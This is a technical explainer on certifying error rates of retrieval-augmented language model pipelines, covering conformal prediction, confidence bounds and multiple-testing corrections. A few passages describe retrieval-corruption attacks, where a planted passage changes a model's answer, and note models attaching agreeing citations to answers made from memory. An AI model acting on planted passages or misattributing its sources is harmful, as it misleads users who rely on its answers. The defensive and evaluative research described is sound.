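# Statistical certification of retrieval-augmented language model pipelines

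## The retrieval pipeline and what a guarantee about it can say

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and a large language model writes an answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Web search products such as Google's AI Overviews use it, as do organisations that want to answer questions from private records that no public model saw in training. A model invents less when it works from fetched text, but it can still be wrong. Someone who wants to use such a system in a clinic or a law office will want to know how often it is wrong, and under what conditions that figure holds.

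A certificate is a stated bound on the pipeline's behaviour that holds under stated assumptions, either provably or with a stated probability. "At most 10% of the answers are wrong" and "no single planted document can change this answer" both become certificates once someone states the conditions under which they hold. The two claims concern different failures and rest on different evidence, so it helps to describe the pipeline first.

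### From documents to an answer

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline to resemble the ones companies run. Before any query arrives, software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The retriever then compares each query with the stored chunks and returns the k closest matches, called the "top-k" passages (k is often between three and ten). A reranker, a second model that processes the query and the passages together, reorders the list and drops the lowest-ranked ones. The remaining passages go into a prompt along with the query and an instruction to answer from them. A language model, the generator, writes the answer.

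Each stage can lose the answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, a chunk boundary fell just after the sentence saying that the firm Sunrise Holidays had introduced an online booking platform. The retriever found the right document, but the generator received only the sentences after the boundary and replied that the platform "is not specified". In another case, the query was about the financing of two companies, but every top-ranked passage concerned only one of them.

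Models can also give wrong answers when the prompt contains the right text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted benchmark queries by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to construct a plausible answer. The models of the time still gave wrong answers to a fair share of the queries with sufficient text. When the text was insufficient, they gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, although the strongest models also got 35–62% of those queries right, presumably from memory or partial evidence. A generator may also add claims that no passage supports. When asked for a patient's medical history, Leung and colleagues' system described Parkinson's disease in someone whose records showed no sign of it.

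The proportion of errors that come from retrieval rather than generation depends heavily on the pipeline and the questions. Of 832 wrong answers on one English dataset, Leung and colleagues' automatic classifier attributed 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time, and it attributed more errors to generation than they did. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of its system's failures to retrieval and 31.0% to generation, but retrieval accounts for 47% on a trivia dataset full of obscure facts. In *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026), retrieval accounts for 149 of 200 wrong answers. The proportions also change as engineers improve a system. When Leung and colleagues repaired the chunking and passed more passages along, errors fell from 832 to 534, and the generator's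 share of them rose from about a third to more than half. A guarantee that covers only the retrieval step would therefore have left out most of the remaining errors.

All of these counts concern errors that occur without an attacker, and Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude adversarial inputs. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which someone plants a passage in the document collection, for example one stating that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. A single such passage among the top-k can change the answer.

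### Correct answers and faithful answers

The Mount Fuji answer matches its source exactly, so it is faithful in the sense that a retrieved document supports it, but it is incorrect. An answer can also be correct even if the document it cites does not support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife.

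This matters for certificates because the same text can score very differently on the two properties. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025), small models wrote long answers, each from three Wikipedia passages. For one Llama model, 91.0% of the individual claims were true, but the passages supported only 37.3%. The gap is probably wider than it would be for a system working on private records, because many of the questions were general "how does this work" questions, which a model can answer largely from memory. Even so, a developer could report an error rate of about 6% or about 63% for the same output, depending on which property the loss measured.

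Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also caused the model to produce it. They find that up to 57% of citations fail the second condition, because the model answers from memory and then attaches a document that agrees. A reader cannot detect this from the answer. Most certificates that mention faithfulness require only that the documents support the answer.

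To measure either property on a long answer, researchers first break it into atomic claims, single statements that someone can check one at a time. A language model usually does the splitting. An entailment model, a classifier trained for this task, then takes a passage and a claim and scores how strongly the passage supports the claim. Fadeeva and colleagues give the example of a passage saying that most chestnuts ripen within a 10–30 day period, and a generated claim that this is the best time to harvest them. Their scorer returned 0.61, which seems about right for a claim that goes a little beyond its source.

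A judge model is a general language model that labels answers or claims as correct or incorrect, usually against a reference. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both a scorer and a judge model. The system uses the scores to choose which claims to keep, so a bad scorer makes the output less useful without necessarily breaking the guarantee. The judge model's labels determine which claims count as errors. If those labels are wrong, the certificate bounds the rate of errors as labeled by the judge model, which may not be the rate the user cares about.

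### Five things a certificate has to name

A certificate can be misread unless it specifies the quantity it bounds, the population of queries, the assumptions, the target level and the failure probability. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a whole pipeline in these terms, and its result shows why each one matters.

The guarantee concerns a risk, meaning the expected value of a declared loss between 0 and 1. In Kang and colleagues' standard example, the system generates several texts, and the loss is one minus a word-overlap score between the reference text and the best of them. A risk of 0.10 then means that the best text's score averages 0.90. If the loss were instead 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the same risk would mean one wrong answer in ten.

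A guarantee applies to the stream of queries that the calibration set represents. A calibration set is a batch of labelled examples that the developers keep out of tuning and use only to compute a bound or a threshold. Its link to future queries is exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and future examples would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Draws without replacement from a finite pool also satisfy it, even though they are not independent, so exchangeability is somewhat weaker than the usual textbook assumption of independent draws from one distribution. A team meets the assumption if it picks 500 queries at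 random from last year's log and certifies the answers to the rest of that log. The assumption no longer holds if customers start asking about a new product, or if someone replaces half the document collection.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is normally marginal, which means that it holds on average over all queries. For a method that returns a set C(X) for a query X with correct answer Y, marginal coverage means

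P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha,

where alpha is the target level. Conditional coverage demands the same inequality separately for every value of X. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the difference with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, marginal coverage is exactly 90%. Nothing in the guarantee rules this out. Full conditional coverage would, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates a known impossibility result: no method achieves it without degenerate sets. A practical compromise is to demand the target level within each of a few groups chosen in advance.

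The certificate also includes two numbers, a target level alpha and a failure probability delta. Alpha is the highest risk, or the highest rate of missed coverage, that the user accepts. Delta is the chance, over the draw of the calibration set, that the certificate is wrong. If delta is 0.05, a team that repeated the procedure many times with fresh calibration sets would issue a false certificate at most about one time in twenty.

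Some guarantees have no separate delta. The coverage inequality above doesn't need one because it already averages over the draw of the calibration set. The coverage that a particular user gets can still vary, and Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, it will typically lie between 88% and 92%. A worst-case proof about a deterministic system involves no sampling, so its failure probability is zero.

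### Four kinds of guarantee

The weakest kind of guarantee is that a returned set contains the right item. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. Their method returns the first as supporting evidence and the second as refuting evidence. With a 90% target, the support set contains at least one truly supporting passage for at least 90% of the claims for which the retriever fetched one. The reader still has to work out which passages in the set support the claim, and in the main experiment fewer than half of those in an average support set did.

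Sets of candidate answers suit a human reviewer better than a chatbot, since, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out, a system that must return one answer or abstain cannot do much with several candidates. An average-risk guarantee applies to the single answer. Suppose a helpdesk system answers every query it receives, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer. A certificate at a target level of 10% then means that in the long run at most one answer in ten is wrong. Kang and colleagues' certificate is also an average-risk guarantee, but with the different loss described above.

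A selective-risk guarantee applies to systems that may decline to answer, and it bounds the risk among the answers they give. If the helpdesk receives 1,000 queries, answers 400 and passes the rest to staff, a 10% bound allows about 40 wrong answers. *BalanceRAG* (2026) offers this kind of guarantee for a system that can answer from the model alone or with retrieval. The guarantee does not fix the acceptance rate, which is the share of queries answered. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) follows older work on selective prediction in calling this rate "coverage", a term that elsewhere means how often a set contains the right answer.

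Guarantees against attack work differently. Xiang and colleagues fix one query and its retrieved passages, and allow an attacker who knows everything about the system to insert a limited number of passages with any content in any position. They then try to prove a minimum answer quality that holds under every such attack. For a factual question, this minimum is either 1, meaning the answer always stays correct, or 0, meaning there is no proof. The certified accuracy is the share of test queries with a minimum of 1. On a set of questions about current events, their system answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. For queries that it answered correctly but could not certify, an attack might or might not succeed. Their experiments concentrate on one planted passage among ten, and allowing more planted passages would require a new proof.

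### Why "90% certified" is ambiguous

Suppose four vendors each describe their system as "90% certified", and a hospital sends each system the same 1,000 queries. If we ignore sampling variation and the failure probability, "90% certified" could mean any of the following.

| Guarantee | What 90% means for the 1,000 queries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the right item | About 900 or more of the returned sets contain it | Which item in the set is right, and how large the sets are |
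| Average risk | About 100 or fewer answers are wrong | Whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients |
| Selective risk | At most about one in ten of the answers given is wrong | How many of the queries get an answer |
| Survival under attack | For 900 of these queries, a proof shows that the answer stays correct within the attack budget | How the system does on other queries, or against a larger attack |

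One of these figures cannot be converted into another. A system can return the right passage in 90% of its sets and still give the wrong answer most of the time, because the generator uses the passages incorrectly. A selective system can meet its bound while answering only five of the 1,000 queries. The 90% in the last row is a count of proofs on a particular test set. Using it to predict results on future queries would require a further statistical argument, with its own calibration data and exchangeability assumption.

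A buyer should also ask how each vendor treats an empty answer. Under a convention that Chen and colleagues criticise, an output counts as factual even if the system has removed every claim from it, because it contains no false statement. A system that filters claims can therefore meet a 90% factuality guarantee partly by returning empty answers, and the figure alone does not show how often this happens.

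## From a benchmark score to a certified error rate

Engineers usually improve a RAG pipeline by varying the chunk size, the number of passages, the reranker or the prompt, running every version on the same questions, and keeping the version with the best average score. This is a reasonable way to find a good pipeline, but the winning average does not bound the error rate on future queries. The questions are only a sample, and another sample would have given a different score. Part of the winner's lead is also luck, because the team chose it for its score on those questions. If the team returns to the same questions after every change, it gradually fits the pipeline to them.

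Suppose a pipeline makes 35 errors on 500 held-out questions, an observed error rate of 7%. The buyer wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong (alpha = 0.1) and accepts a 10% chance that the certificate is false (delta = 0.1). We assume for now that the team chose this pipeline before seeing the 500 questions, and that the questions are independent draws from the queries the pipeline will receive.

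### Bounds for a single pipeline

A pipeline with a true error rate of 10% would average 50 errors on 500 questions, but some samples would contain only 35. To certify the target, the team has to show that such a lucky sample is improbable. It can do this with an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that is at least as large as the true error rate with probability 1 − delta.

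Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. Write R for the true risk, R̂ for the average loss on the sample and n for the number of questions. If the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − delta

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ).

In the example, the square root is √(2.303/1000) = 0.048, so the bound is 11.8% and the team cannot certify the 10% target. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every loss between 0 and 1, including the most variable one, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

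A loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one allows a sharper calculation, because the number of errors then follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial bound, also called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest R for which

P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ delta,

where k is the observed number of errors and Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent questions when each goes wrong with probability R. For 35 errors in 500 the bound is 8.7%, so the team can certify the target. It can reach the same verdict with a test. If the true error rate were 10%, the pipeline would make 35 or fewer errors with probability 0.0123. This probability is the p-value, and the team certifies the pipeline when it is no larger than delta. With 500 questions, up to 40 errors would have been good enough.

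Many losses in RAG are graded, such as one minus a word-overlap score, and the exact binomial bound does not apply to them. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the standard deviation of the observed losses, σ̂:

R ≤ R̂ + σ̂ √( 2 ln(2/delta) / n ) + 7 ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1)).

The Bernstein bound also needs independent losses between 0 and 1. For the 35 errors it gives 11.2%, barely below Hoeffding's 11.8%, because right-or-wrong losses vary a lot. If a graded loss had the same average of 0.07 but a standard deviation of only 0.1, the Bernstein bound would fall to 9.5% and Hoeffding's would not change. The last term in the Bernstein bound makes it loose on small samples. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* works out exactly when the Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's, and at delta = 0.1 it never is with fewer than 35 examples.

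Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, present the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration. They advise using the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is 0 or 1, and a betting-based bound for graded losses. They also describe the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 and comes close to the exact answer when the loss is 0 or 1. Its p-value is the smaller of two quantities,

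exp( −n h(R̂, alpha) ) and e × P( Bin(n, alpha) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), R̂ is below alpha, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example these are 0.063 and 0.033, so the pipeline passes.

| Bound | Losses it covers | Upper bound for 35 errors in 500 | Certifies 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Any between 0 and 1 | 11.8% | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | Any between 0 and 1 | 11.2% | No |
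| Hoeffding–Bentkus | Any between 0 and 1 | 9.4% | Yes |
| Exact binomial | Only 0 or 1 | 8.7% | Yes |

All four rows describe the same pipeline and data, so when two studies report different certified error rates, part of the difference may come from the inequality rather than the systems.

More data also tightens the bound, though slowly. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Bates and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a calibration set is large enough when the bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations, this took about 1,000 examples for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. A smaller set still gives a valid certificate, but the team will reject some pipelines that meet the target.

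### The best of fifty

The p-value of 0.0123 assumes that the team chose its pipeline before the test. If the team instead ran 50 configurations on the 500 questions and picked the best one, with 35 errors, the p-value would no longer be valid, even though that configuration's answers would be the same. The p-value is the chance that one given pipeline with a 10% error rate would do this well. The chance that at least one of 50 such pipelines would do this well can be higher.

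If all 50 had a true error rate just above 10%, none should be certified. If their errors were also independent, the chance that at least one made 35 errors or fewer would be about 46%. The chance that at least one made 40 or fewer, and so passed the uncorrected test, would be about 98%. Real configurations tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers both figures, but the chance that an uncorrected test wrongly certifies at least one is still far above its stated delta.

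The Bonferroni correction deals with this by requiring each of the N configurations to reach a p-value of at most delta/N. A configuration that misses the target then passes with probability at most delta/N. There are at most N such configurations, so the probability that any of them passes, called the family-wise error rate, is at most delta. This bound holds however strongly the configurations' results depend on one another.

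With 50 configurations, the p-value must be at most 0.1/50 = 0.002. The selected pipeline's p-value of 0.0123 is too large, so the team can no longer certify the 10% target. The exact binomial upper bound on its error rate rises from 8.7% to 10.9%. Certification would have required 31 errors or fewer. The pipeline's 35 errors would have been few enough if the team had corrected for at most eight configurations.

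*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this effect on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, the two leaders in its snapshot of 173 models are tied at 79.2%. The paper repeatedly resamples the tasks and ranks the models again, and estimates that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. In 2025, new models raised the top score 13 times, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated contribution of luck to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

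To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 points after it. The corrected score is a better estimate of the top model's ability, but the true value can still lie on either side of it, so a buyer cannot treat it as a certificate.

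Prompt tuning creates the same problem inside a single project. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. For each shortlist of prompts, they compared the winner's score on the questions used to pick it with the score from a rule that weights the prompts using one part of the questions and scores them on another. The winner's score was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of this gap probably reflects real differences between prompts, because the rule gives nearly equal weight to prompts whose scores differ by a few points and so averages in prompts that really are worse than the winner.

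A correction for 50 configurations also assumes that the team can list all 50 before it sees the results. In practice, an engineer reads the wrong answers, changes the prompt to deal with them and runs the same questions again. Each new prompt depends on the earlier results, and a different sample of questions would have led to different prompts, so nobody can say how many configurations the correction should cover. The simplest remedy is to tune the pipeline on one set of questions and compute the certificate on another set that nobody has used.

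### Testing in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction divides delta among all 50 configurations, including those nobody expects to pass. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats certification as a multiple-testing problem, which lets a team choose a less wasteful correction. For each configuration, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds alpha. The team computes a p-value for each hypothesis, applies any procedure that holds the family-wise error rate below delta, and keeps the configurations whose null hypotheses are rejected.

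One such procedure is fixed-sequence testing. The team orders the configurations without looking at the calibration data, then tests them in that order, each at the full delta, and stops at the first failure.

Suppose the team ranks the 50 configurations by their scores on a separate development set, then tests them in that order on the 500 calibration questions. The first makes 37 errors (p = 0.027) and passes. The second makes 35 (p = 0.012) and also passes. The third makes 44 (p = 0.21) and fails, so testing stops. The team can certify that the second configuration has an error rate of at most 10%, although the same data failed under Bonferroni.

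The team does not need to divide delta among the tests, because a false certificate can occur only if the first configuration in the order whose true risk exceeds alpha passes its test. This happens with probability at most delta. If that configuration fails, testing stops and no bad configuration gets a certificate. Later configurations cannot add to the probability of error, because the team reaches them only after the error has already occurred.

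The drawback is that a bad order can leave a good pipeline uncertified. If the configuration with 44 errors had come first, the team would have certified nothing. The team can reduce this risk by starting at several points in the list and dividing delta among them. With five starting points, each test runs at 0.02, which the pipeline with 35 errors would still pass. However, the ranking must not use the configurations' errors on the calibration questions themselves. Otherwise the configuration with the fewest errors, which may just be the luckiest of the 50, would always come first, and the test would be no better than the uncorrected one.

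A development set also needs labels. If the team had only the 500 questions, it could choose a configuration on half of them and test it on the other half. At the same error rate, the configuration would make 17 or 18 errors on 250 questions, with p-values of about 0.05 and 0.08 respectively, so it would still pass either way.

The team may choose any of the configurations that pass, even by comparing their accuracy on the calibration questions, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. Kang and colleagues apply Bonferroni in this way to settings such as the number of retrieved examples. *BalanceRAG* uses a graph-based method related to fixed-sequence testing because neighbouring thresholds lead to similar decisions, which Bonferroni ignores.

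### The split conformal rule

A different kind of argument produces sets of answers. It uses the ranks of the calibration scores and needs no inequality like Hoeffding's. The team chooses a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits a query, for instance one minus the model's confidence in it. On each of n calibration queries it computes the score of the correct answer. Split conformal prediction then sets a threshold at the

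⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉-th smallest

of these scores. For a new query, the system returns every candidate that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and alpha = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. To see why this gives 90% coverage, suppose the unknown score of the correct answer to the new query is added, making 100 scores. If the calibration queries and the new query are exchangeable, and assuming for now that there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) identifies this uniform rank as the reason the method works for any data distribution.

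If the new score has rank 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so the 90th smallest calibration score is larger than the new score and the set contains the correct answer. If the rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below the new score, and the set misses the correct answer. The set therefore contains the correct answer with probability 90/100, exactly the target. Ties can only increase this probability.

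*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles any n in its proof by substituting infinity for the unknown score. If the calibration set is too small, the threshold is therefore infinite. With eight scores, for example, the rule requires the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the system returns every candidate. This set meets the guarantee but is uninformative.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A poor score leads to large sets, but they still contain the correct answer 90% of the time. However, the team has to choose the score without using the calibration data. If it tuned the score on those 99 queries, their correct answers would tend to get better scores than the new query's correct answer, and the ranks would no longer be uniform.

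### Three ways to choose a threshold

Coverage is a loss of a particular kind, equal to 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument to other losses. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, for example by returning larger sets, and let B be the largest possible loss. Their rule picks the smallest λ for which

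(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

The second term sets the unknown loss on the new query to its maximum, so at the chosen λ the average of all n + 1 losses is at most alpha whatever the new loss turns out to be. Because the queries are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most alpha. This last step holds only if the loss never rises as λ rises, which ensures that the λ chosen without the new loss is at least as cautious as the one the team would have chosen with it.

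The result bounds an expectation over the draw of both the calibration set and the new query. Risk-controlling prediction sets, the method of Bates and colleagues, instead bound the risk with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ, then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and at every larger one.

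The running example shows how much the two guarantees differ. Suppose the pipeline returns sets of candidate answers, with 500 calibration questions and a target of 10% missed answers. Conformal risk control requires (k + 1)/501 ≤ 0.1, where k is the number of sets that miss the correct answer, so it accepts a threshold with up to 49 misses. A risk-controlling set based on the exact binomial bound accepts at most 40. If the scores have no ties, a threshold with 49 misses has a true miss rate above 10% in about 48% of random draws of the calibration questions. With 40 misses, this happens in about 7.5% of draws.

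An operator who calibrates many systems may be content with a guarantee on the average, since the good and bad calibration draws balance out. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year depends on a single draw, so it will probably prefer the high-probability guarantee and accept the larger sets. Conformal risk control, which controls the average, is less conservative. For independent draws from a continuous distribution, its expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target, which with 500 questions and a 10% target means between 9.6% and 10%. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on tumour images with a 10% target, the average risk over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the target.

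Risk-controlling prediction sets also need a loss that never increases as λ increases. The team can then scan any number of thresholds without a Bonferroni correction. Let λ* be the point where the true risk equals alpha. The method can pick too small a λ only if the upper bound at λ* lies below alpha, and this one event has probability at most delta.

Many settings of a RAG pipeline are not monotone in this way. Extra passages may first supply the missing fact and then distract the model. Selective risk can also rise as the confidence threshold rises. Suppose a system gives 50 answers with confidence above 0.8, of which 4 are wrong, and 20 answers with confidence above 0.9, of which 3 are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the error rate from 8% to 15%. Learn then Test still works in such cases because it tests each configuration separately, and it allows several settings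 to vary at once. However, it requires a finite list of configurations and a correction for multiple testing, and it may not certify any configuration.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption about the data | Needs a monotone loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Coverage of at least 1 − alpha, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable | Yes, but larger sets satisfy this automatically |
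| Conformal risk control | Expected loss of at most alpha, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable | Yes |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Risk of at most alpha with probability at least 1 − delta | Independent draws | Yes |
| Learn then Test | Risk of at most alpha for every certified configuration, with probability at least 1 − delta | Independent draws | No |

Using conformal risk control on a non-monotone loss is a serious mistake. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever target α the user sets. They repair this by replacing each loss at λ with its highest value at λ or any more cautious setting. This restores the guarantee but can make the system far too cautious if the original loss moves up and down a lot. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying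 the same operation to the average loss, which produces a lower risk curve, but the rule then compares that curve directly with α, without the finite-sample correction.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the original proof into two steps. First, monotone losses make the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that one extra calibration example does not change it much. Second, stability implies risk control. A team that can establish stability in some other way therefore no longer needs the loss to be monotone.

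### How a certificate differs from an error bar

Some benchmark reports attach an error bar to the score, and it is natural to ask whether that is already enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers report the standard error of every score, which for right-or-wrong answers is

√( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the observed accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the pipeline with 35 errors the standard error is 1.1 points, and the interval for the error rate runs from 4.8% to 9.2%. A reader of this error bar would also conclude that the pipeline is below 10%. With 500 questions, one pipeline and a moderate error rate, the error bar and the exact bound agree well.

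Miller's interval and the exact binomial bound diverge on small test sets. Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, which is accurate only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The worst case is a perfect score. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The exact binomial bound on the error rate at delta = 0.1 is 10.9%, so a perfect score on 20 questions does not certify a 10% error rate, which would take at least 22 questions, all answered correctly.

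Stricter error targets require more examples. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tried to certify a 5% error rate separately for each language in two multilingual datasets. Certifying a threshold at that target requires at least 45 error-free examples. In the larger dataset, no language had more than 26 at the strictest threshold, and the study could not certify a threshold for any of the 66 language–dataset combinations.

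Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones over the exact binomial interval, which they consider too wide. Bates and colleagues, who have a different goal, recommend the exact bound. Someone describing a model's accuracy wants an interval that is right about 95% of the time without being wider than necessary, while a certificate has to keep its failure probability below delta for every possible true error rate. With an approximate bound, that probability can exceed delta for some error rates. In the running example the choice hardly matters, since the one-sided Wilson bound is 8.6% and the exact one 8.7%. Selecting the pipeline from 50 candidates had a much larger effect, which an ordinary error bar doesn't account for.

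Error bars are most useful for comparing systems. If a second pipeline makes 40 errors on the same 500 questions, its accuracy is one point lower, but the 95% interval for the difference extends 3.3 points either way. Miller advises computing the difference question by question, because two systems usually find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points, which is still too wide to rank the two pipelines. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, notes that even on a few thousand questions a two-point gap is often within the noise. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), a random subset of 50 MMLU-Pro questions could reliably rank two models only when their accuracies differed by about six points. These comparisons don't establish whether either system meets a buyer's 10% error target,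 since even a clear winner can exceed it.

Error bars and high-probability certificates both assume that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often violate this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Suppose the 500 questions in the example came from 100 documents, five to a document, and the pipeline always got all five right or all five wrong. The 35 errors would then amount to 7 failures in 100 independent trials. The exact binomial bound would rise from 8.7% to 11.5%, and the team could not certify the 10% target even for a pipeline it had chosen in advance.

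## Bounding the average error of a whole pipeline by calibration

The bounds in the previous section apply to any system whose losses lie between 0 and 1. A team can therefore bound the average loss of a whole RAG pipeline by scoring its output on calibration queries, regardless of which stage causes the errors. Kang and colleagues present C-RAG (2024) as the first framework to do this for RAG. They take the statistics from earlier work and add a generation procedure with adjustable settings, a bound that allows for some change in the queries, and a theorem intended to prove that retrieval lowers the certified risk. The statistical bounds are sound if read as bounds on an average, but the theorem has serious problems.

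### What the pipeline returns

C-RAG's generation procedure has three settings: the number of retrieved examples, the number of answers to generate and a diversity threshold. A configuration is a choice of value for each setting. The retriever finds the stored examples closest to the query, and a template places them before the query. The language model then samples answers until it has the required number, and the system discards any new answer that is more similar to an earlier one than the threshold allows.

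Kang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a trick question, "Which team won the 2020 World Cup?" Without retrieval, a Llama-2 model's answer was that the pandemic had prevented the tournament. With one retrieved text about the World Cup's four-year cycle, its answer was that the 2020 World Cup "has not yet been held". When the model generated three answers, all three were versions of the same mistake. With a diversity threshold of 0.5, the three answers were that the tournament had not yet been held, that the pandemic had stopped it, and that 2020 was not a World Cup year.

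Only the last of these is right, but the set scores well because its loss is that of its best answer. Identifying that answer requires the reference text, which a user does not have. If a model is right on 30% of independent draws, at least one of five draws is right 83% of the time. The certified error rate for five answers would then be near 17%, but a user who reads one at random would be misled 70% of the time. The two rates agree when the system generates a single answer, as it does in most of the experiments.

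The retrieved items also differ from the documents in most RAG systems because each is a worked example, an input with its correct output. When the task is to write a subject line for an email, the retriever supplies other emails with their subject lines. These show the model what a good subject line looks like, but they usually do not contain the answer. The certificate would also apply to a pipeline that retrieves ordinary documents, since the statistics do not depend on what the retriever returns, but the experimental results may not hold for such a pipeline.

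### What the bound covers

For one configuration, C-RAG computes the average loss R̂ on the calibration examples and turns it into an upper bound with the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality from the previous section. The bound is the lowest target level at which the p-value is at most delta. If the average loss is 0.20 on 500 examples and delta is 0.1, the bound is about 0.23.

Kang and colleagues write this guarantee as

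P( R(T(x), y) ≤ bound ) ≥ 1 − delta,

where T(x) is the output for query x and y is the reference text. This looks like a promise about a single response, namely that at least 90% of responses have a loss below 0.23. A simple case shows that it cannot mean this. Suppose the loss is 1 on 20% of queries and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.20 and the bound of 0.23 is valid, but one response in five has a loss of 1.

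The proof in the appendix shows that the expected loss is at most the bound, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the calibration set. The expectation is over both future queries and the randomness of the model's sampling. The proof starts from a candidate bound that exceeds the expected loss, then applies two inequalities that limit how far a sample average can fall below its expectation.

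The difference matters for anyone trying to prevent rare, severe errors. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that individual outputs with excessive risk can still occur, and suggest that more calibration samples would help mitigate them. More samples would bring the bound closer to the true average but would not make bad responses rarer.

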